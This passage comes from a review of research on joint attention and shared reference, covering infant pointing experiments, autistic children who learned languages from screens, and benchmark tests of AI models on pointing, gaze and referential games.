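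Infants' reactions when an adult misunderstands their pointing give the rich reading some independent support. Tomasello and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12-month-olds pointed at interesting things, such as puppets, and the adult responded in one of four ways. She smiled at the infant and ignored the puppet, looked at the puppet and ignored the infant, did nothing, or looked back and forth between them with obvious pleasure. Only the last response satisfied the infants. After the others, they tended to point again, and over repeated trials they pointed less for that adult. In a related experiment, an adult reacted happily but looked at the wrong object, and infants pointed again at the right one. Apes in the experiment by Halina and colleagues reacted the same way whether or not the person understood them.

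These reactions suggest that infants want an adult to attend to a particular thing with them, but they don't establish that infants grasp the full structure of shared reference. Tomasello and colleagues consider it unclear whether one-year-olds understand that a person who points wants both of them to know she is pointing. Children of one or two don't appear to hide their communicative intentions the way the guest with the empty wine glass does. The evidence that children care about being understood is better at 30 months. At that age, they correct an adult who misunderstands their request, even if the adult hands over the right thing by luck.

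The experiments by Liebal, Moll, Haberl and their colleagues all come from one institute in Leipzig, and each infant contributed only one or two responses. Ganea and Saylor's results make it less likely that the basic effect depends on one laboratory's methods. They do little to settle the dispute about association, because a different adult also brings different associations to mind.

### Whose pointing children trust

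An infant can understand a gesture and still not act on it. Kachel, Moore and Tomasello (2018), in *Two-year-olds use adults' but not peers' points*, tested 37 children in an object-choice task with three cups. Thirteen played with an adult and the other 24 in same-age pairs, taking turns to point and search. Children used the adult's pointing to find the toy significantly more often than another child's, and they chose at chance when another child pointed.

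Children pointed just as accurately for each other as for adults, although less often. Kachel and colleagues had also tried to make the adult's gestures resemble a child's by having her sit at eye level, rest her forearm on the table and stay silent. Children already responded differently to adults and to each other on the first trial, so they probably arrived with different expectations of the two.

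Two-year-olds pointing live are less predictable than a trained adult, so Kachel, Moore and colleagues (2020) ran a follow-up, *Toddlers prefer adults as informants*, in which 96 two- and three-year-olds watched life-size videos of adults and children pointing in closely matched ways. Children again made more use of the adults' pointing, especially at age two. Yet the 57 children who provided usable eye-tracking data were equally likely to follow an adult's or a child's pointing with their eyes. They had noticed where the other child was pointing but did not treat it as a reason to look there for the toy.

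The two-year-olds may have doubted that the other child knew where the toy was, or that a child of that age would point to help. If so, they were wrong, but it was reasonable for them to ignore the gesture. If two-year-olds who can use an adult's pointing choose at chance when another child points, then apes' choosing at chance does not show that they cannot understand pointing.

### Learning what someone knows by watching

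Fourteen-month-olds seem to depend heavily on having taken part in an experience themselves to know what an adult has experienced. *Fourteen-month-olds know what others experience only in joint engagement* (2007) used the task in which the adult has missed one of the toys. Infants succeeded if they and the adult had looked at the two familiar toys together, even without handling them, but failed if they had only watched the adult share those toys with another person.

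Infants rely less on shared experience to judge what an adult knows at 18 months than at 14 months. *How 14- and 18-Month-Olds Know What Others Have Experienced* (Moll and Tomasello, 2007) compared three ways an adult could get to know two toys. She played with them together with the infant, examined them alone while the infant watched, or looked on from a distance while the infant played. At 14 months, infants could tell which toys she knew only if they had played together. At 18 months, they could also tell after watching her examine the toys alone. Neither age group could tell if she had only looked on.

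The older infants had therefore found a second way to work out what an adult knew, without having shared the experience. A well-known experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon suggests that even 15-month-olds may be able to do this. The researchers measured how long infants looked at an adult's actions and concluded that the infants kept track of where she believed an object was, although she had never interacted with them. However, other laboratories have had difficulty reproducing results of this kind, and Moll and colleagues point out that looking longer at something demands less than deciding what an ambiguous request means.

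An adult who had seen a stranger delight in the same toy three times would have a good idea which toy she meant when she came back and asked excitedly for "it". The 14-month-olds in that situation had the same evidence but chose at random, which shows a limit on how infants of that age use what they see. A machine that records who has handled what need not have the same limit.

The experiments are less informative about how infants acquired these abilities. Every infant had already spent a year or more sharing toys, meals and games with adults, so researchers cannot determine what that earlier experience contributed by comparing an adult who shared the last ten minutes with one who did not. To investigate that, they need learners who had far less joint attention while acquiring language.

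## Language learned without joint attention

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes joint attention as necessary for the first words that children learn. A single child who learned first words without any joint attention would refute that claim. But the refutation would cover only what the child had learned, and a child can know the word "spoon" without understanding why someone is holding one up.

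Most of the evidence comes from autism. Autistic children follow or invite other people's attention less than most children do, and clinicians treat this as a central sign of the condition. Yet many of them learn to speak. *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism* (Kissine, Saint-Denis and Mottron, 2023) estimates that 50–60% of autistic children speak little or not at all at around age three, but that 60–80% have developed language by six or seven. These children have had less joint attention than others, but not necessarily none.

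### Counting in a language nobody speaks at home

Some autistic children use a language that nobody around them speaks, which researchers call unexpected bilingualism. *Early manifestations of unexpected bilingualism in minimally verbal autism* (Gagnon, Ostrolenk and Mottron, 2026) examined how common this is by questioning the caregivers of 296 children aged two to six. Of the children, 119 were autistic, 102 had other diagnoses, such as a language delay, and 75 were developing typically. A child counted as unexpectedly bilingual if they named letters or numbers in a language absent from their social surroundings.

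Dolan (2026), in *Unexpected bilingualism is surprisingly common among young autistic children*, reports unexpected bilingualism in 38.7% of the autistic children, 14.7% of those with other diagnoses and 12% of the typically developing children. Caregivers named only non-interactive media, such as online videos, television and tablet games, as sources of the autistic children's unexpected languages. Just over half of the autistic children were minimally verbal (they spoke few words or none), and unexpected bilingualism was not linked to how much a child could say.

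The study relied on what caregivers remembered and noticed. In *When language surprises*, a podcast from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, Ostrolenk suggests that the true rate is higher, because parents may mistake a foreign language for babble. She also recalls parents who learned from a Spanish-speaking daycare worker that their child was counting in Spanish. That story suggests the study could also have overestimated the rate, since the child evidently did know a Spanish speaker.

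The measure itself is a more serious limit, because a child who counts to ten in Spanish may have memorised a song. Gagnon and Ostrolenk say that some of the children went on to speak the unexpected language, but the study did not follow them past the age of six, so it can't show how many. Gagnon adds that most of them also used the local language to some degree, and that social interaction may have helped them learn.

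Some autistic children seem to start learning language through letters. *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do*, another study based on parents' reports, found 14 whose first spoken word was the name of a letter or a word they had read. This is some evidence against the claim that first words require joint attention, although these children may well have shared attention with a parent, for example while singing the alphabet together.

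### Learning English from screens

There is better evidence that some children learn more than labels this way. In *Enhanced pitch discrimination in autistic children with unexpected bilingualism*, Dumont, Belenger and colleagues (2024) studied 46 autistic children aged 9 to 16 from French-speaking homes, 12 of whom had learned English from screens. Six of those 12 had spoken their first words in English, or in English and French together, so they did not already speak another language when they began speaking English.

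To check that the children were not just repeating lines from videos, Dumont and colleagues gave them a standard English test on which native speakers average 100. The ten who took it averaged 65, with scores from 45 to 100. That is low, but the 12 children averaged only 74 on the French version, although they had grown up surrounded by French.

According to their caregivers, such children may replay a favourite clip hundreds of times. Dumont and colleagues suspect that this repetition lets them concentrate on the sounds and structure of the language. In their experiment, the children who had learned English from screens were better than the others at telling apart two tones of slightly different pitch. In *Exploring Unexpected Bilingualism in Autism*, Dumont, Belenger and colleagues (2025) then tested 11 such children with three-word nonsense sentences. If the first word was "fal", the last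 was always "nuf", whatever the middle word was. English has similar patterns, as in "she often runs", where "she" requires the "s" on the verb. These children picked up the pattern faster than other autistic children and non-autistic children did. Both abilities could help with learning a language from recordings, but years of replaying videos could also have produced them.

Unlike the octopus on its telegraph cable, these children could see what the speakers were talking about. Cartoon characters look at things, point at them and react to each other, so the children could watch plenty of joint attention, although they took no part in it.

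Forsblom, Lyberg Åhlander and Sundstedt (2026), in *Screen language dominance*, describe "Stella", a nine-year-old autistic girl from a Swedish-speaking family in Finland. She spoke almost only English from about two and a half until five, then only Swedish until she was nine. She then scored 90 on a test in English and 74 on the Swedish version, despite years of speech therapy in Swedish. The two versions have different norms, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Many of her early phrases came from the cartoon *Peppa Pig*, but she adapted them. At three, while jumping on a trampoline, she called "Mommy is trying, come on, come on!" to get her mother to join in. So she learned English from screens but practised it with people, and her mother and siblings sometimes answered in English.

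Forsblom and colleagues doubt that learning a language from screens is specific to autism. They cite a study in which children at Swedish preschools used English they had probably learned from screens, and note that little research has examined how much language typically developing children can learn this way. Gagnon and colleagues' study gives some support to this doubt, since 12% of the typically developing children in it named letters or numbers in an unexpected language.

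### What typical infants learn from recordings

Laboratory experiments suggest that typical infants learn little from recordings. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American infants twelve play sessions with Mandarin speakers. Afterwards, the infants could tell apart two Mandarin sounds that infants who hear only English become worse at distinguishing. Infants who received the same material as video or audio recordings did no better than infants who had heard only English. Sarah Roseberry and colleagues (2014) found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from an adult in the room and from an adult on a live video call, but not from a recorded video.

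The video call's success suggests that the children needed an adult who responded to them. That is not quite evidence that they needed joint attention, because a responsive adult also keeps a child interested and speaks when the child is listening.

These results also don't contradict the reports about screen learners, because the amounts of exposure were very different. Kuhl's infants had about five hours of Mandarin in total. Stella watched screens for two to three hours a day, or roughly 900 hours a year, often rewatching the same episodes. Interaction may make learning much faster without being the only way to learn.

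### Joint attention and who learns to speak

The best argument that joint attention matters in autism is that it helps predict which children will speak. Dumont and colleagues cite four studies in which autistic children with weaker joint attention were more likely to remain minimally verbal. Kissine and colleagues reviewed 71 studies to see how far the connection extends. Where a study reported several results, they used the one that best accounted for other influences.

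| What the study found about autistic children | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Joint attention predicted language beyond the first steps | 28 |
| Joint attention predicted only the first steps | 20 |
| No clear connection, or language despite low joint attention | 23 |

The first group of studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Half did not control for non-verbal intelligence, which could improve both joint attention and language. Eleven included children who did not clearly meet the criteria for autism, and such children tend to do better at both. Kissine and colleagues found only two studies that unequivocally supported a connection between joint attention and advanced language.

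They consider the evidence much stronger that joint attention helps children start speaking. But some children became fluent despite low joint attention, including in a few fairly large studies of 90 to 180 participants. In one of these, children with low joint attention were more likely not to develop language, but among those who did speak, joint attention did not consistently predict how their language grew.

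Counting studies is a crude method, because a small study can easily miss a real connection. The children may also have shared attention in ways the researchers missed, since the usual tests look for behaviour typical of non-autistic toddlers. On the other hand, a connection between joint attention and speech doesn't prove that one causes the other. Kissine and colleagues cite analyses of therapies that train social communication. The therapies improved children's joint attention but had no significant overall effect on language.

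Joint attention could therefore make speech more likely without being necessary for it. Similarly, having a teacher makes a person more likely to learn the piano, but some people learn without one.

### A model trained on one child's video

A machine can learn words without any partner at all. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a child called Sam sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model had two parts, one for images and one for words, and learned as follows:

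1. The first part turned a frame of the video into a list of numbers.
2. The second part turned the transcript of what someone said at that moment into another list of the same length.
3. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words belonged together, and less alike when they did not.

To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames, only one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, scored 66.7% on the same test. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 34.7% on pictures from outside Sam's recordings, as Dolan (2024) reports in *AI learns language through the experience of a single child*. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that the smaller model was very good at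 "sand" and "car" but no better than chance at "hand" and "room".

This was an early result, and later work has mostly confirmed it. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate models on recordings from three children, including Sam, and tested them on 41 kinds of things. The best models for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43%. Training on about three and a half times as much video from the same child raised accuracy on the original test only a little, to 63.2%. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, gained 2.6 percentage points over the original model by first picking out possible objects and following them from frame to frame. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) showed that a model can learn words from a single pass through a child's recordings in chronological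 order, whereas earlier models went through them many times.

These models have few useful moments to learn from. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 19 children and found that speech closely matched what the child could see in only about 12.6% of utterances. The figure was around 16% in some families and closer to 8% in others.

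The models had no one to share attention with, but the recordings contained the results of joint attention. Sam's camera turned with his head, and adults tend to name what a child is already looking at. A model could learn "ball" from those moments, and so gain some of the benefits of shared reference, without knowing that two people were attending to the ball together.

The weakest result, a score of 43%, fits this explanation. Vong and Lake suggest that this model did worse because the child's parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. Filming the same rooms with a fixed camera could test how much the models depend on joint attention. If a model learned far fewer words from that video, even though the objects were just as visible, then much of the original models' success would have depended on where the child was looking.

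### Knowing the words and knowing what someone wants

All this evidence is about sounds, words and grammar, and very little of it is about what a speaker wants. Kissine and colleagues deliberately left out measures of pragmatic language, which is the use of language in context. Dumont and colleagues tested the children's English and confirmed that they could produce their own sentences, but did not report whether the children could interpret an ambiguous request. Vong and colleagues tested only nouns. Their original model averaged the words of each utterance, ignoring their order, so it could not have distinguished "the dog wants the boy" from "the boy wants the dog".

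Stella's case is slightly more informative. Following directions was among her weakest skills in both languages, but the test uses explicit directions for this, so a low score may reflect trouble with memory or grammar more than with understanding intentions. When she was five, specialists noted that her speech seemed "more like commenting than purposeful communication". At nine, while playing an online drawing game with a cousin, she said of a character, "she does not have to be a monkey if you want." She was clearly considering what her cousin wanted. By then she had also had more than five years of speech therapy, with 35 to 40 sessions a year, that focused partly on social interaction. She may have needed that interaction to understand what people wanted, even though she had learned English without it, but growing older may also explain the change.

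In another case, a child's vocabulary is far ahead of his ability to follow ordinary speech. *Visual recursion without recursive language* describes an 11-year-old autistic boy, A., whose first words were captions he read aloud from picture cards. He does not point to show people things. He scored at the level of a four-year-old on a vocabulary test, but his family has to speak to him in slow, simplified Spanish for him to understand instructions. They avoid pronouns so that he does not have to work out what a word like "it" refers to, and they offer a choice such as "pear, or banana?" instead of asking what he wants. However, A. also has great difficulty with grammar, which may be the main reason he needs simplified speech.

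Researchers could study the difference more directly by repeating the infant experiments on ambiguous requests, in English, with children who learned the language from screens. If a child understood every word but chose a toy at random, learning the language would not have been enough to know which toy the speaker meant. If the child chose the right toy, the result would be harder to interpret, because even a child who learned English entirely from cartoons has spent years living with other people.

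## Tests of AI models on pointing gestures and gaze

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, have also learned words without sharing attention with anyone. They can name most things in a photo of a kitchen. But if someone points at a shelf and asks "What is this?", a model has to work out what the finger is pointing at. In tests published in 2026, models were much worse at this than people.

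### From a finger to an object

A vision-language model gets no separate signal that someone is pointing. It divides the image into small patches, turns them into lists of numbers, and processes these together with the words of the question. The hand takes up only a few patches. To answer correctly, the model has to do the equivalent of the following:

1. Find the hand and recognise that it is pointing.
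2. Estimate the finger's direction in three dimensions from a flat picture.
3. Extend that line into the scene and find the objects near it.
4. Choose one of them, using the wording of the question as a guide.
5. Answer the question about that object.

Most models have no separate parts for these steps. In *Beyond Language* (March 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues built SV-CoT, a system that makes some of them explicit. It names a direction, traces an imaginary ray, lists the objects along it and checks them against the words, and it can reply that none of them fits. Every model in their test was told where the hand was and had to draw a box around the target. On real first-person photos, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B drew a close enough box 70.1% of the time, SV-CoT 81.8% and people 91.8%, so finding the hand is not the only difficulty for models.

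Estimating the direction is hard because people do not always point along the finger. In *CAPE*, Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found that the target in photos of people pointing often lies on a line from the head through the fingertip. Sometimes it lies closer to a line from the wrist through the fingertip, for example when the person is looking at the camera. They trained one model on each line and added a module that picks between the two answers.

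### EgoPoint-Bench

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced EgoPoint-Bench, which tests AI models on pointing gestures as a camera in smart glasses would capture them. It has 10,567 simulated examples and 1,162 real ones. For the simulated images, software placed a virtual hand in a 3D room, turned it until the index finger aimed at a chosen object, and discarded the image if anything blocked the line between them. For the real ones, eight volunteers wore smart glasses in places such as shops, flats and zoos, pointed at things that interested them, and said what each one was.

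The questions concern an object's category or colour, its use, its position or the text on it. Some are trick questions, for instance about a part the object doesn't have. The wording has three levels:

- The first mentions the gesture, as in "the object I am pointing at".
- The second only suggests a place, as in "that thing over there".
- The third uses a bare pronoun, such as "this".

Li and colleagues tested the models on all the real examples and on 1,929 simulated ones. Three volunteers answered 1,000 of the questions for comparison.

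| Score in April 2026 | Simulated scenes | Real scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 72.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on simulated pointing | 81.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| Guessing | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

Mentioning the gesture in the question did not reliably raise scores. In simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.0% when the question mentioned pointing, 59.0% when it only suggested a place and 59.5% when it used a bare pronoun. In real scenes, the corresponding scores were 72.6%, 65.2% and 72.8%. If the models were failing because they overlooked the gesture, as Melis and colleagues think chimpanzees often do, a reminder should have raised their scores. The comparison is imprecise, though, because each simulated object appears in only one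 question, so the three wordings were tested on different objects.

Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Usually the model had either picked something right next to the finger or ignored the gesture and picked something eye-catching elsewhere. Less often, it found the right object but answered the question wrongly. In one photo, a person points at a white jacket, but the perspective makes the finger appear closer to a brown one. Both models got the question wrong, making the same kind of mistake as Povinelli's chimpanzees.

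The choice between "this" and "that" can also help a listener tell which object a speaker means, since people tend to use "that" for distant things. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (July 2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, asked four open models to describe a disc on a long table. The models' choice of words did not shift with distance as people's does. In Japanese and Korean, they almost never used the word for distant things. The study tested how models use these words, so it does not show whether they would understand them when someone else uses them.

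### Training on pointing

After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on simulated pointing, its score rose by 23 percentage points on simulated scenes and 14 points on real ones. On real scenes, this only brought it level with Gemini 3 Pro, which had received no such training.

The gain on real scenes was also uneven. The model improved by 35 points on trick questions but by only 13 on basic questions about things like category and colour. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, improved by 26 points on trick questions and by one on basic ones. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning to reject false assumptions, which doesn't require following a pointing finger. Still, the trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered more than half of the 400 examined cases that models had got wrong, including many where a model had chosen the wrong object.

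Software aimed the hand in the simulated images, so nobody meant anything by the gesture. Training on these images still made Qwen3-VL-8B better at identifying what real people had pointed at. This is good evidence that a model can improve at finding the referent without taking part in joint attention, although Qwen3-VL-8B had already learned from a vast amount of material that people produced.

Another approach is to give the model the position of the hand directly. Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, did this in March 2026 with what they call hand intent tokens:

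1. For each frame of a video, existing software estimates the positions of 21 points on the hand in three dimensions, which gives 63 numbers.
2. A small network turns those numbers into one token, a list of numbers in the format the language model uses for words and images.
3. The model receives this token next to the image tokens for the same frame. If the software is less than 50% confident that it has found a hand, it adds nothing.

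The researchers tested the method on EgoPointVQA, their own set of 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 real videos from smart glasses. Before any training on pointing, the open model InternVL3-8B identified the object 66.1% of the time. Training on videos of pointing raised this to 68.5%, and adding the hand tokens raised it to 75.0%. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip onto the video helped less, reaching 70.2%. Giving the model the coordinates as text made little difference.

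The models also did worse at identifying the object when given only the clearest frame of each gesture than when given 32 frames from the whole video. A still image may therefore leave out useful evidence, such as how the hand moved into position.

The benefit of the hand tokens is less certain than these figures suggest. Requiring 70% confidence instead of 50% reduced the score to 64.9%, lower than without the tokens. Choi and colleagues also compared these settings on the test questions, so choosing the best one may have inflated the result. GPT-5 identified the object 75.6% of the time without hand tokens, so explicit information about the hand doesn't seem essential, though it may help a small model catch up with a more capable one.

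### Clicking instead of pointing

*DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system for controlling a robot arm in which a person clicks on an object in the robot's camera image, shown on a tablet, so the system doesn't have to interpret a hand gesture. Other software outlines the object and tracks it as it moves, and the robot receives the outline along with any spoken or written instruction. The person can say "put this into there" while clicking twice, or click without saying anything.

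In one task, the robot had to put a soft toy of a kind it had not seen in training into a particular basket. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with clicks and in 2 of 12 with words alone. A version trained only on verbal instructions succeeded in 4 of 12. In another task, the robot had to put a block into one of several identical bowls. It had learned to count the bowls from the right. When the verbal instructions gave the bowl's position from the left, it succeeded in 4 of 15 attempts with words and 13 of 15 with clicks. But when the robot had to pick up blocks using familiar instructions, the version trained only on words did better, succeeding in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 12 for words and clicks together.

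These results show how much a robot gains from knowing which object a person means. They provide little evidence of whether it can work out what the person wants done, because the designers had already limited the possibilities. The robot has been trained to put a toy in a basket when someone clicks on the toy and then the basket. It has no way to interpret those clicks as a request to look at the toy, or as a question about why the toy isn't in the basket.

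### Where someone is looking

*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell where a person is looking. The researchers photographed a man at a table with two to four objects and asked the models which object he was looking at. The study first appeared in June 2025, and a later version added GPT-5.2.

| Correct answers | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
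|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The human scores come from an earlier set of photos that was about equally hard.

In some of the photos, the man kept his head still and moved only his eyes. With three or four objects on the table, GPT-5.2 chose the one his head was facing more often than the one he was looking at. Sharper images did not help, and telling it the objects' names from left to right raised its score by only about two points. So it could apparently see and name the objects but made little use of the direction of his eyes. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to answer without explaining their reasoning, which may have lowered the scores of models that do better when they reason through a problem.

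The researchers suspect that the models' training data contains too few pictures in which the head and eyes point in different directions. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE on some of their own photos. Its accuracy on other photos with this mismatch rose from 15.7% to 34.2%. That supports their explanation, but the same three people appear throughout the photos, so the model may have learned something about those faces.

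The most recent scores come from *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 33 models on photos from existing collections. On multiple-choice questions about what a person was looking at, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 60.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.0%. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better. The researchers' own model, also called LookAnything, is much smaller and was trained on about 300,000 questions related to gaze. It scored 76.4%, compared with 39.4% for the model they built it from. As with pointing, specific training helped a great deal. But in everyday photos the head usually faces what the person is looking at, so the result does not show that LookAnything has learned to read eyes.

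General models were nearly as good as LookAnything at judging whether someone was making eye contact with the camera. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 82.4% and LookAnything 84.7%. Eye contact is an ostensive cue (a sign that someone means to communicate), so a robot that can detect it has some evidence about whether a gesture is meant for it.

Tang and colleagues also included questions that a model should decline to answer because the description fits more than one person or thing. For example, a question about "the man in the blue shirt" has no clear answer if there are two such men. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 62% on these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5%. These low scores may be more worrying than the models' mistakes about gaze, because a listener who doesn't notice that a description is ambiguous won't ask which man the speaker means and may answer about the wrong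 one. The models may have detected the ambiguity and guessed anyway. LookAnything scored 81%, but its training had included questions of this kind.

### Holding the gesture fixed

Much of the gap between models and people seems to come from poor spatial perception. Models tend to choose whatever is near the finger or in front of the face. They improve when researchers give them labelled examples, tell them where the hand is, or replace the gesture with a click, none of which requires the model to share attention with anyone.

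However, the annotators who marked the targets in EgoPoint-Bench's real photos consulted the volunteers to confirm which object each one had meant, especially in cluttered scenes. A model trained on such labels would benefit from the agreement these people had reached about what was meant.

These tests are much less informative about social intentions, because the question normally states what the person wants to know. When someone points at a mushroom and asks "Can I eat this?", the model only has to work out that "this" means the mushroom to understand the question. If the same person points and says "Oh, there!", the model also has to work out why they are pointing at it.

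To test that, researchers could adapt Liebal and colleagues' experiment with infants. Every trial would end with the same short video, in which a woman called Maria points at a blue mug and says "Oh, there!" to a household robot. The model would also receive a recording of the previous ten minutes from the robot's camera, in one of four versions:

1. Maria and the robot have been packing a picnic together.
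2. Maria and the robot have been collecting things for a charity shop together.
3. The robot has been packing a picnic with Maria's husband while she was out.
4. The robot has been packing a picnic with Maria's husband while she watched from the hall. The robot could see her in a mirror, but she didn't know that.

Maria probably wants the mug in the picnic basket in the first version and in the charity box in the second. In the third, she has no reason to expect the robot to connect her gesture with a picnic, so it should look at the mug or ask what she means. The fourth resembles the case of the secretly read diary, so a gesture alone shouldn't be enough there either. People may disagree about the fourth version, so researchers would need to collect human answers to compare with the model's.

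A model that gave different answers to the first two versions would be using the recent past. If it also distinguished the first from the third, it would be tracking who had shared that past, not just continuing with what the robot had been doing. The third recording could begin with Maria carrying the empty basket in from the car, which would make it harder for a model to succeed by associating her with picnics.

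The researchers should also ask the model which object Maria is pointing at, or tell it, so that an error in identifying the object isn't counted as a failure to understand her. They should ask what she wants and what the robot should do as separate questions.

A pass would show that a model can learn from human data how people use shared experience, without having grown up sharing experiences. If the model distinguished the first two versions but treated the third like the first, it would often misunderstand people who had just come into the room.

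## Tests of AI models in conversation and on vague instructions

A robot that can't tell why someone is pointing at a mug could ask. People build shared reference as they talk, and after a few minutes two strangers may need only a word or two for something that first took a paragraph to describe. Researchers have tested whether AI models can build shared reference in games where two partners have to identify the same objects. They have also given models incomplete instructions to see whether they guess what is missing correctly, ask about it, or carry on and get it wrong.

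### Agreeing on a name

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published the best-known version of the game in 1986. In it, two people each have copies of the same abstract figures, made from the pieces of a tangram puzzle, and neither can see the other's copies.

1. One player, the director, has the figures in a set order and describes them one by one.
2. The other player, the matcher, tries to put their own copies in the same order. Either player can say anything.
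3. They repeat the task several times with the same figures in a new order.

The figures have no ordinary names. The director offers a description, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or suggests a better one. Once the two agree on a description, they keep and shorten it, so later rounds take fewer words and fewer turns.

Psychologists call this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. It holds only between the two people who made it, unlike the meaning of "basket", which every English speaker knows. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the game with pictures of baskets, and by the third round one pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent". Someone who joined in the fourth round would know what a rodent is but not which basket to pick. The game therefore tests personal common ground, which a model can't have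 absorbed from its training data.

### Twelve baskets

Zeng and colleagues had 89 pairs play four rounds over text chat. The director saw 12 baskets in order. The matcher had the same 12 plus four others, so the matcher could not identify the last ones by elimination. Each role was played by either a person or GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in the first round | Average change per round |
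|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points |

Human pairs ended above 90% accuracy and used about 75 fewer words with each round. The AI pairs ended at 77%. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy fell quickly, and the average trend implies roughly 40% by the fourth round.

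The last row is the most relevant to whether a model can work out what a person means. The pairs in that row started badly and did not improve (the small change could be due to chance), although they used more words and turns than any other pairs.

In the transcripts, when GPT-5.2 was the director with human partners, it kept adding new descriptive words in later rounds, so the pair never settled on a name. It also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher who understood the description perfectly would still put the basket in the wrong place. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from losing track of a list, which has little to do with shared reference.

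Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground", but their follow-up, in which they let pairs of GPT-5.2 reason more, casts doubt on part of that conclusion. In the main experiment, they set the model's reasoning effort to "none" so that it would reply quickly, although their prompt asked it to think briefly before each message.

| Reasoning effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
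|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Low | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| High | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

With 12 baskets, each mistake lowers accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, so the pairs that reasoned ended with about one mistake or none, as good as the human pairs. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 out of 12 correct can improve by only one basket. However, they ran each setting at most twice, which is too few to establish that reasoning prevents the decline, and they did not test a reasoning model with a human partner.

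Their conclusion about efficiency is better supported. The pairs that reasoned still wrote long descriptions and repeated them. A full description can be accurate every time, but it is the kind a speaker would give a stranger.

Copies of the same model may also have an advantage that doesn't come from the conversation. When GPT-5.2 played with Gemini 3 Pro, the pairs started at 83% or 92%, depending on who directed, and ended at 50%. Its pairs with Claude Opus 4.5 started at 25% or 33% and ended at 8% or 63%. These figures also come from only one or two runs each, but Zeng and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Jones and colleagues, in which pairs of people and pairs of AI models both became more accurate over 50 rounds of naming tangrams, while mixed pairs did poorly. Two copies of a model presumably pick out the same features of a basket to mention. If so, they have a kind of communal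 common ground, like two paediatricians who have never met, that they don't have with the people they are supposed to help.

### Knowing when to check

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a building task for two partners. A Helper sees a pattern of four blocks and gives instructions to a Worker, who tries to recreate it from 24 pieces, many of them similar. The same few pieces come up in four successive puzzles, so a pair can reuse the names it has already used for them. Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's progress.

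Pairs solved more puzzles with this shared view, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next with or without it. In earlier research, human pairs who lost the shared view made up for it by describing things in more detail and asking more questions. But with GPT-4.1, clarifying questions and corrections became rarer without the shared view. In one exchange, a person asked "is that right?" and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board, then moved on to the next piece. In another, a person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to make the same correction in the next puzzle.

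People did more of the adapting. GPT-4.1 mentioned the identification numbers it used to move the pieces, and some people began using them in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers became shared names only because people had learned the model's way of referring to the pieces.

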